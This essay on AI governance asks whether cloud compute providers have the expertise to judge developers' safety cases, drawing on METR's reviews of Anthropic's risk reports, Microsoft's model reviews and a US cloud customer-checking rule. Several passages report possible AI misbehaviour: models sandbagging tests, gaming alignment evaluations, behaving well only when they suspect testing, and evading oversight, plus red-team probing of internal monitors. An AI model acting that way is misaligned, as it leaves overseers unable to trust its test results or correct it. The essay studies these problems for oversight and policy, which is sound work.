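# Compute providers and AI safety duties they lack the expertise to judge

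## What a compute provider can see and what it would be asked to judge

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its data well. This takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and many of the companies that train models rent the chips from another company, called a compute provider. The provider's customer, which trains the model or puts it to use, is called the developer. A number of proposals for regulating AI since 2023 would require compute providers to help with enforcement by refusing computing power to developers that have not met their safety duties.

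A third party, the regulator, sets those duties and may license the developers that meet them. Proposals vary widely, sometimes even internally, in how much they leave the provider to work out for itself. It might only have to confirm that a developer holds a licence, which is close to clerical work, or it might have to decide whether the developer's model is safe, which is a research problem on which specialists disagree. A company that runs data centres has had little reason to employ those specialists.

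### Why regulators look to the provider

Overseeing AI through compute providers is attractive because a provider can restrict or end a customer's access at any time. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contrasts this with exported chips, which the government cannot call back or control once they have left the country.

Providers can also easily spot large customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the reporting threshold in a since-revoked US executive order, would occupy about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Egan and Heim point out that purchases near this scale usually go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that the companies that allocate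 chips for training also serve the finished models, though that work arrives as many small, often automated requests.

Heim and colleagues described four roles a provider could play for a regulator. Securing means protecting the data centre, and the valuable models inside it, from theft and attack. Record keeping means logging who used how much computing power and when, which helps investigators after an accident. Verifying means checking that customers are who they claim to be and that the work on the chips is the kind they declared. Enforcing means limiting access or cutting it off.

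They want to keep verification separate from enforcement because a provider can act on what others have found. For example, it can cut off a customer based on a law-enforcement agency's findings without verifying anything itself. The ability to cut off customers is therefore a good reason to make the provider an enforcer, but not a reason to think it knows when to do so.

### What the provider sees

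Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on banks' customer checks. It would apply above a set threshold of computing power. Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would identify the company, its directors and the people who ultimately own it, check the names against government registers and lists, and ask in general terms what the computing power was for. Warnings would go off at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would keep records, watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, and report any customer matching a high-risk profile that the government had defined. None of this involves opening the customer's code or data, which are trade secrets.

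Providers already hold most of the information such a scheme needs. They have customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, though a customer who wants to hide can fake much of this. Billing data is far harder to fake because the provider knows how many chips of each type it allotted and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the computing power the customer can have used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers total each customer's use from such logs and bills.

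Providers can also see the traces that a workload leaves in their hardware. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect this data to keep the service running well. A big training run keeps its chips steadily busy, sends regular patterns of traffic between them and exchanges little with the outside internet. In one body of research that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on such data reached 95% accuracy at sorting AI workloads across ten model designs. They are wary of this figure because researchers in the field mostly generated the data by running the workloads themselves, under tidier conditions than in a commercial data centre, and because a 5% error rate could mean too many false reports to a regulator.

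Power draw alone can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces. From these, software could distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. An ordinary power meter for a whole building gives much less detail than a fast, dedicated probe on one chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that such meter readings cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation.

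Even if these methods became perfect, the provider would know for certain only that its customer was training a model, and roughly how large the run was. It could not tell whether the customer was training the model carefully, because a power trace carries no information about that.

The provider does not see the developer's code, data or model design. It also cannot tell which evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) the developer ran. Heim and colleagues state that checking this is not currently possible without direct access to code and data, and providers generally promise not to look at either unless maintenance or the law requires it. Some providers also sell a service whose hardware prevents them from looking, and similar hardware might one day let a customer prove selected facts without revealing the rest. A provider's records also cover only its own hardware,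 so they would not show tests that a developer ran on its own chips or on a competitor's. Much safety work, such as consulting biologists about what would be dangerous, would not appear in any provider's records because it does not involve computing.

### What there would be to judge

To justify going ahead, a developer would probably present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components of a safety case: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds.

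Suppose a developer called Larkfield wants to rent 20,000 chips for ten weeks to train its model Heron further. Larkfield claims in its safety case that the improved Heron will not give meaningful help to an untrained person trying to make a dangerous virus. As evidence, it gave the current Heron 200 questions about laboratory mistakes. Heron got 34% right, while practising virologists averaged 60%. Larkfield set its danger threshold at 50% and forecasts that the extra training will raise Heron's score to 42%. The case holds as long as only Larkfield's staff use the model.

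That is about as simple as a safety case gets, and a reviewer still has a lot to ask. Buhl and colleagues describe what has to be assessed in each part. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds a set of working recommendations, drawn from a review of a case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Applied to Larkfield, the questions come out roughly as follows:

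- What decision does the case support? Is it only the ten weeks of training, or the release afterwards as well?
- Why does it cover viruses and leave out, say, break-ins to computer systems?
- What counts as "meaningful help", and who chose that standard?
- Is the system Heron alone, or Heron with a search engine and other tools attached?
- Who counts as staff, and what would stop one of them from walking off with a copy?
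- When does the case expire? By the tenth week Heron will no longer be the model that Larkfield tested.
- Does the conclusion follow? A model could score 42% overall and still be an excellent tutor for the one step that usually defeats amateurs.
- How strong is the evidence? Did the testers try hard to get Heron's best answers? Had it seen the questions in training, or could it have held back on purpose?
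- What doubts remain, and are they small enough to go ahead?

### Two different gaps

A provider would struggle with some of these questions because it lacks the facts, and with others because it lacks the expertise, even if Larkfield handed over every fact it had. The visibility gap is the difference between what a checker would need to see and what it can see, however expert it is. The competence gap is the difference between what a rule requires a checker to judge and what the checker has the expertise to judge.

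Six people spent about four person-months on the DeepMind review, with limited contact with the company. Early on, they found they could not establish what DeepMind counted as severe harm in this case, whether the case covered the model alone or the model with its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind could have settled each point by answering a question.

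Another of their objections needed no inside information at all. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned AI could not cause severe harm without the stealth of the most skilled humans. The reviewers replied with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Nobody had hidden anything; a bad change went through a trusted channel and ordinary controls failed to stop it. Anyone could have looked that up, but it took people who know how safety arguments go wrong to see that it counted against this one. (Their second example, a trading firm that lost over $460 million through faulty code, is weaker, since the reviewers themselves had put the financial threshold for severe harm at $1 billion. Expert review is open to dispute as well.)

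If the provider had everything Larkfield has (the code, the training data, the test logs and Heron itself), its engineers could confirm that the evaluation took place and that Heron scored 34%. But this access would not help them judge whether 200 questions about laboratory mistakes measure what an amateur could achieve with Heron's help, or whether 50% is the right threshold. Buhl and colleagues list expertise and access separately when they describe a good review body. It should have expertise in AI and risk assessment and the capacity to review cases in depth, as well as powers to gather information and access to the model.

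Hiring a specialist or two would only partly help, because specialists have not agreed on what a sound safety case looks like. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reported no standardised guidelines for how developers should assess confidence in their cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from safety engineering, argue that much of the AI work uses the term "safety case" without following the method. In one published example, they found no argument connecting the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. They also object to cases that justify a release after the fact, because they think a case should shape the system from the start of development. They warn that a badly made case becomes "paper safety", a file that rubber-stamps whatever the developer wanted to do. A provider that had to approve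 safety cases it could not follow could easily end up producing such files.

### Three designs

A credential check is among the lightest duties that a law could place on a provider. The regulator, or a body it trusts, has already examined Larkfield's case and issued a credential, meaning a licence, certificate or registry entry that records the decision. The provider confirms that the credential is real and current, belongs to Larkfield and covers this kind of training run. It does not reassess the question about viruses.

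A law can add a red-flag duty to that check, requiring the provider to stop, ask or report when it sees facts that cast doubt on the credential or on how the customer is using it. For example, Larkfield's licence might cover 20,000 chips when it orders 60,000, or Larkfield might declare that it is serving customers while the traffic between its chips looks like training. The usage monitoring that Egan and Heim propose could supply warnings of the second kind. The provider has to use some judgment, but about orders, chips and customers, which it deals with every day.

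Substantive review is at the far end. The provider reads the safety case and judges for itself whether Larkfield has met its duty, so it has to answer every question in the list above.

A credential check is only as reliable as the credential. If the regulator's staff cannot judge Heron either, the regulator has the same competence gap as the provider. Buhl and colleagues expect regulators to have trouble attracting enough expertise, and suggest that they may have to pay above their usual salaries. Even so, a single body that reviews every case can learn from each one, while a dozen providers would each have to build the same team and would see only their own customers. The case for substantive review by providers is strongest where no regulator issues credentials, because the provider may then be the only outsider able to stop the run. Good judgment by the provider would be more valuable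 in that situation, but the lack of a regulator doesn't make the provider any better at judging.

### Where the proposals blur

The proposals do not always keep these designs separate. Heim and colleagues give checking whether a deployed system has an "adequate license or certification" as an example of verification. That is a credential check, at least if "adequate" means the right licence for the activity. In their main discussion of verification, they write that providers can "check if mandated or adequate risk practices are applied". "Mandated" suggests a list drawn up by someone else, which a provider could go through if it could see the practices. Deciding whether practices are adequate requires substantive review, and the passage leaves unclear who would make that judgement. By Heim and colleagues' own account of what providers can observe, a provider could not even tell whether the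 developer had run a given evaluation.

They say that their conceptual model is not a blueprint, and one of their more concrete suggestions is only that the provider ask, before a very large run, for proof that the developer has notified the government. Other proposals are similarly vague. Egan and Heim's list of possible duties includes "seeking confirmation" that the customer has implemented safe-development practices, should the voluntary commitments of AI companies become law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have the customer check include "confirmation of compliance with safety regulations". A confirmation might be the customer's signed statement, a certificate from a regulator, or the provider's own finding. A signed statement takes almost no effort and proves little, a certificate depends on the regulator, and a finding by the provider could take months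 of expert work per customer. If a statute required "confirmation" without defining it, providers, and eventually courts, would have to work out which one it meant.

Providers would also differ in their ability to judge a safety case. Egan and Heim name Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Oracle among the best-resourced companies with the most advanced computing power. Google also owns DeepMind, so it employs people who write safety cases, though whether it should judge its rivals' cases is a separate question. A smaller firm that only rents out chips probably has no such staff. Heim and colleagues expect companies with large AI clusters to have the expertise to classify workloads, but that expertise is in chips and networks and would not help them decide whether Heron could teach someone to make a virus. Under a duty of substantive review, then, a few providers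 might examine Larkfield's case seriously while others just filled in the form. If Larkfield knew its case was weak, it could take its order to a provider that would not examine it closely.

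## Who has managed to judge a frontier model from outside: METR and Microsoft

Very few organisations have tried to judge from outside whether a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is safe. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has probably done so most often. Its staff specialise in testing AI models, and it doesn't sell computing power. Microsoft, a cloud provider, has done it for models it planned to host or build into its own products. METR's work gives an idea of how much expertise a substantive review takes, and Microsoft's of what happens when a provider with that expertise does the reviewing.

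### METR's reading of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the dangers of the models it had built by mid-July. It rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In February it had called the risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

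The argument for that rating amounts to a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, most of them to the effect that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that they probably have no severe hidden misalignment, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. Several of the eight rest on supporting claims. For instance, to show that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models, and its tests of them afterwards.

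Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which included material that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

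Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because of this visibility gap, an equally expert reader of the public report would have missed the weakness.

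For a compute provider, the reviewers' reasons matter as much as their verdict. The provider has to decide before a training run whether to supply chips, and the run is meant to make the model more capable. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot yet do much, the run weakens the argument that it is safe. A provider that supplied chips for the next model because METR's verdict on the July models was "low" would be relying on the review for something it did not cover.

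### What more access added

METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports before, usually with access to more than the report itself. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026 it reviewed a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. For that review, METR (2026) read five passages unavailable to the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

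Another review, from May, shows what specialists add. Anthropic had argued in February that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes that case as resting mainly on a survey of 16 of Anthropic's own staff. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which a careful non-specialist with the survey responses could have caught. METR's larger objection was that the survey provided little evidence about the risk however one counted the answers, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

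METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but it had since run its own tests on the model, and no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. A provider that had only the developer's report and read it well would have rejected a conclusion that METR thought correct, and it could have accepted that conclusion only for poor reasons.

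METR's deepest look inside Anthropic so far ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined how much AI had sped up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) lists what METR received, including test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers who could explain the numbers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. One analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumed distribution of question difficulty, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

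After eleven weeks of unusual access, the specialists still had a wide range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. If a law told providers to refuse chips to any developer past such a threshold, a provider would need to know whether the threshold had been crossed, and METR could say only that it was plausible.

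Other companies could not simply have checked METR's work either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Those developers include some of the largest compute providers.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, a workspace, and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's risk assessors have. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

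OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR is on both companies' lists, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* (2026), but a single specialist with the right access can also achieve a lot. In the spring, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In the autumn, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks reviewing OpenAI's. Both efforts found new vulnerabilities. A large cloud company could easily pay for three weeks of a specialist's time, but it would have more trouble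 finding the specialist, and it has no right to send anyone into the developer's monitoring system.

Specialists have yet to agree on how to test models, as well as on what a sound safety case looks like. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI companies before the science can support it. An accountant can check a balance sheet because there are rules for what it must show. But Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to game them. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made the related point that evaluators' results are hard to compare because their methods are inconsistent.

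### When the model suspects a test

A model may suspect that it is being tested, which can make it harder for experts and amateurs alike to judge. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their developers release them. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

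Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 chances to use a password that it has found but has no permission to use, and the model never uses it. If the model suspected a test in 960 of those cases, the tester can't tell from this result whether it would never use the password or only holds back when it thinks someone may be watching. To find out, the tester would want to look at the cases where the model suspected nothing, but there are only 40 of those, and they may be unrepresentative, for example because they were the simplest scenarios. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the 40 without saying so in its written reasoning.

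A high rate of suspicion is not evidence of bad intent. A well-behaved model might remark that a situation looks artificial and then act as it would have anyway, but the test can no longer show that it did. More realistic scenarios should help, but they take skill to build, and a more capable model may recognize those as tests too. Anthropic's own risk report listed among its limitations that this awareness of tests "may be more prevalent than we believe".

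AISI's figure concerns tests of behaviour, but measuring capability can also go wrong. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 METR tried and failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work by itself on software tasks. A provider required to judge safety would face the same difficulties with less practice. An expert reading Larkfield's results would want to see what Heron had written while answering, in case it had suspected it was being tested.

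### Microsoft's board with OpenAI

Microsoft does have people who can do at least some of this. It became OpenAI's main investor and compute provider in 2019, and two years later the companies set up a joint process for reviewing new models, run by what became known as the Deployment Safety Board. In October 2023, Microsoft described the process in a statement of its AI safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to go to the board before its first release. Their staff prepared files on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, using adversarial tests and sometimes outside evaluations. The board had reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4.

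The joint board carried out substantive review, and Microsoft, a compute provider, took part. But the developer also took part in judging its own model. The board reviewed releases, which come after training, so Microsoft had supplied the chips for GPT-4 long before the model reached the board.

Kevin Roose reported the best-known test of the board in *The New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft, he wrote, had tried out an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. His source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had heard about it from others. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that they had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) adds that OpenAI's independent directors learned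 of the missing approval from an employee, not from management.

The test in India was apparently small, and it is not known whether the model harmed anyone there. But Microsoft, the compute provider, was the company that bypassed the review. It had a search engine to improve and was in a hurry too, whereas in most proposals for using compute providers as enforcers, the provider holds back a developer that is in a hurry.

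It is unclear whether the board still meets. The two companies renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, and their public summary of the new terms does not mention the board. Under those terms, an independent panel of experts will verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most work), but that is a different question from whether a model is safe.

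### Microsoft's checks on Grok

Microsoft had no such partnership with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when it added xAI's Grok 3 to its cloud catalogue in May 2025. In July, the version of Grok on Musk's social network X praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI released Grok 4 the same week. In August, Tom Warren reported in *The Verge* that Microsoft was being more careful with Grok 4. Its staff had spent weeks testing the model with attacks, the model had done poorly, and Microsoft was letting only a few customers try it. At the end of September, Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available to its cloud customers, with its own content filters around the model.

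This is probably the clearest case of a cloud company examining another company's frontier model and slowing its release because of what it found. Microsoft already sold Grok 3 but still examined Grok 4 afresh. Because the model would run on Microsoft's own service, the company could put filters around it, a milder remedy than refusing it.

But this case covers less than a safety duty would. Microsoft was deciding whether to sell a finished product, and it could question Grok 4 and read the answers. It had no say in whether the model should be trained, because xAI had done that in its own data centre. Before Larkfield's run, the improved Heron would not yet exist, so any judgment of it would have to rest on the current version and a forecast.

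Microsoft also had a good reason of its own to test for offensive answers like Grok's, because businesses that pay for a model through Microsoft would blame Microsoft if the model insulted their customers. A provider has less motive to test for a danger like Heron's, where the harm would fall mostly on people who have never dealt with the provider and might never trace the harm back to the chips.

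### Who owns the expert providers

The argument for making providers judge safety is strongest for the few that also develop AI. METR counts Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among the companies that have published policies for handling the risks of frontier models. These companies employ people who can assess a safety case, and unlike METR, they can refuse to supply the chips. It seems wasteful to ask such a company only to check that a licence number is valid.

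These companies are also tied to the developers they would be judging. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They had used the agency's powers to demand documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In return for billions of dollars, the cloud companies had received equity, in some cases a share of the developer's revenue, and various rights to be consulted, exercise some control or have exclusive terms. The developers had to spend much of the money on their partner's cloud services. The partners also shared resources and information, including sensitive technical and business information that outsiders could not get.

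The FTC staff were studying competition, and they did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. They worried that the deals could make it hard for developers to switch providers and give the cloud companies knowledge their rivals lacked. The same terms matter for safety review, because the access that would help a provider judge a model comes partly from the investment that gives the provider a reason to approve it.

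Larkfield's order of twenty thousand chips for ten weeks comes to 33.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, any provider that refused it would lose $84 million in sales. A provider that owned a tenth of Larkfield would also lose money if the delay lowered Larkfield's value. But if the provider were training a competitor to Heron, refusing would delay a rival, and Larkfield could reasonably suspect that this was the real reason. Some providers would be in both positions. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it.

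An investor also has a lot to lose from a disaster, which probably makes large providers more careful than a company with no reputation to protect. This incentive is strongest where the harm is quick and easy to trace, and much weaker where the danger is unlikely in any one year and a rival's model comes out next month.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should have expertise in assessing frontier models, including in how evaluations can go wrong, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The equity condition alone would rule out Amazon and Google as evaluators of Anthropic, and presumably Microsoft, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in the company.

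METR's own independence is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges doubts that METR would pass the independence rules that bind accountants, thinks it has too few staff, and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because METR can publish a bad review but cannot stop a training run, and it depends on Anthropic for continued access. Still, friendships are a smaller conflict of interest than a multibillion-dollar stake, and METR has shown it is willing to say publicly that Anthropic's evidence is inadequate.

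A provider might try to solve its problem by separating its reviewers from its sales and investment teams. That could protect Larkfield's secrets and might make the reviewers more willing to refuse. But they would still work for a company that gains or loses by their answer, and an outsider could not easily tell whether the teams had stayed separate. A stricter rule could bar providers from reviewing developers they compete with or have a stake in. That would remove the conflict but leave most of the reviewing to providers that only rent out chips, which have the least expertise.

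## What US rules drafted for cloud providers asked them to decide

US officials and legislators have drafted several sets of duties for cloud companies since 2024. Most of these duties are to verify who a customer is and to measure how much computing power it uses. None would have required a provider to judge a safety case or to refuse a customer because its model was unsafe. However, one federal proposal came close, probably by accident, to requiring providers to answer the question that Larkfield's safety case is meant to address.

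### The Commerce Department's proposal

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule for companies that rent out computing power. The rule rested on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 about foreign hackers who rent American servers and one from October 2023 about AI. The department's notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), explains that hackers can move quickly from one rented server to the next, and that the government also wanted to know who was behind certain AI training runs.

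The rule would have covered only foreign customers. Its text, reproduced in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), contains five main duties.

| Part of the rule | What the provider would do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Collect and verify the names, addresses, payment details and contact details of foreign customers and their owners | Identity check |
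| Foreign resellers | Make sure resellers run the same checks, and drop those that don't | Identity check, plus some judgment of the reseller's good faith |
| Abuse-deterrence programme, an optional route out of the identity checks | Choose warning signs of hacking, watch for them and respond | Red-flag duty |
| Special measures | Refuse or restrict foreign customers whom the Secretary of Commerce has singled out | Close to a credential check |
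| Training reports | Tell Commerce when a foreign customer trains a certain kind of large model | Measurement or judgment of risk, depending on the definition |

The provider would need a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity, the same test as in banks' customer-identification rules. It would also have to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of the customer or exercised substantial control over it, and have a procedure for refusing or restricting customers it could not identify.

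Under special measures, the Secretary would decide whom to ban, and the provider would only have to apply the decision. Before imposing a ban, the Secretary would need reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign person, or people in a particular country, were using American cloud services for cyberattacks. The Secretary would also consult other departments and consider the effect on legitimate business. A ban would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it.

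The rule does not require providers to check that a customer has a license for a training run, because no US body issued such licenses, and none does now. A June 2026 executive order calls on developers to submit advanced models for federal review, but the review is voluntary (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Which models a provider would have to report

The reporting duty is the hardest to apply. It covers a foreign customer's transaction that would or might lead to the training of a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". To apply that phrase without further guidance, a provider would have to know whether the customer was training a model, what kind of model it was, and, before the model existed, what it might be able to do when finished.

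The definition builds on the term "dual-use foundation model", which means a model trained on broad data with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. One of the rule's examples is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to make biological weapons. Larkfield denies almost exactly this about Heron in its safety case. Another example is a model that evades human control through deception, a danger that even METR could not confidently rule out from Anthropic's report.

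The definition also refers to capabilities that could "aid or automate aspects of" a cyberattack, including social engineering, such as tricking people into giving up passwords. A provider needs no expertise to apply this part, because almost any competent language model can write a deceptive email. But a provider that applied it literally would report every foreign customer training a large model, and Commerce would learn little about which ones were dangerous.

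Commerce planned to solve this by publishing technical conditions and updating them as the technology changed. A model that met them would count as covered, and the notice calls the Secretary's determination a "binding interpretation" of the phrase. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the 2023 order would cover a model if it required more than 10²⁶ operations and its developer trained it on a cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would need roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the type of arithmetic.

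With a threshold like that, the provider mostly has to do arithmetic. By Heim and colleagues' figures, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 5.4 million H100 chip-days. Larkfield's order of 20,000 chips for 70 days comes to 1.4 million chip-days. If those chips are similar to H100s, that is about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold, so the order might seem to need no report even if Larkfield were foreign.

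But Larkfield has trained Heron before, perhaps on another provider's chips. If the threshold counts all the computation that went into the model, the present provider can't work out the total from its own bills and has to ask Larkfield. Other conditions could be even harder to apply. The same order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for developers' own reports on models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a provider can't apply a condition like that without knowing what the data is. Technical conditions would have largely spared providers from judging which models were worrying, since Commerce would have decided that, but providers might still have lacked the information to tell whether a model met the conditions.

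The wording also leaves a small legal doubt, because it covers models that meet the conditions without explicitly excluding those that don't. The phrase "binding interpretation" suggests that the conditions were meant to be the whole test, but a provider's lawyers would still have wanted the rule to say that it covered only models that meet them.

### What a provider had to know and report

Providers would have had to report only transactions of which they had "knowledge". Commerce borrowed the term from export-control law, where it covers awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts, so a provider could not have protected itself by telling sales staff not to ask what the chips were for.

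Commerce gave four examples of cases a company would have to report. In one, the customer's agreement sets out a model that meets the technical conditions. In another, a US company invests in a foreign developer, partly by providing computing credits, and has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train such a model. In a third, a company training a model for a foreign customer realises partway through that it will meet the conditions. In the last, a company trains a model on machines housed in someone else's building, and that company, not the building's owner, would have to report. These companies learn the facts from dealing with the customer or doing the training themselves, and none of them would have to search a customer's private code.

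Another clause points towards more active monitoring. In its yearly certification to Commerce, each provider would have to describe the tools it used to detect training runs that might produce a covered model. This assumes the provider has such tools, though the rule does not specify how well they must work.

The provider would have to file the report within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, the arrangements for protecting the trained model from theft, and any serious security breaches in the past four years. Commerce could ask follow-up questions. The form has no place for evaluation results or a safety case, and the provider would not have to state whether it thought the model was safe. The provider could supply the chips without waiting for Commerce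 to respond.

### The providers' objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small or medium-sized cloud providers, data centres, web hosts and domain registrars, opposed the rule. It argued that providers could not tell which models to report, because Commerce had not yet published the technical conditions and apparently did not plan to take public comments on them. It added that providers cannot monitor what customers run on their servers. Even if they could, it said, they were "not artificial intelligence companies" and probably lacked staff who could tell whether a piece of software met the conditions.

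The complaint about the missing conditions seems fair, because a company can hardly plan for a duty whose central term the government will define later. The claim about monitoring is too broad. A small web host may not know what its customers run, but it doesn't have tens of thousands of H100 chips to rent. Heim and colleagues found that commercial providers often already collect data about workloads. How much the lack of expertise matters depends on the conditions. Counting operations is ordinary engineering for a large provider, but deciding whether a model could help someone find software flaws requires other expertise.

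The coalition asked Commerce to let providers rely on customers' certifications about their own models. It pointed to US rules on television captions, which let a distributor rely on a programme maker's certificate unless it knows, or should have known, that the certificate is false. This would help providers more than the government, because the developer knows its model best but also has the most reason to lie if it wants to avoid a report. Certification would work better for size than for capabilities, since a provider could check a claim about size against its own billing records.

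Providers had reason to want a clear answer, because the rule allowed a civil fine for a violation of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. On Larkfield's $84 million order, the fine could be $168 million.

The coalition also objected to the identity checks. To find its foreign customers, a provider would have to check every customer, including Americans. Commerce had estimated 20 minutes and $39 per check, whereas the coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 and at least 31 days on a review. The two figures probably cover different amounts of work, and few small cloud accounts would need the review a bank gives a large company. The coalition's stronger evidence came from a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had concluded in 2023 that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign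 hackers.

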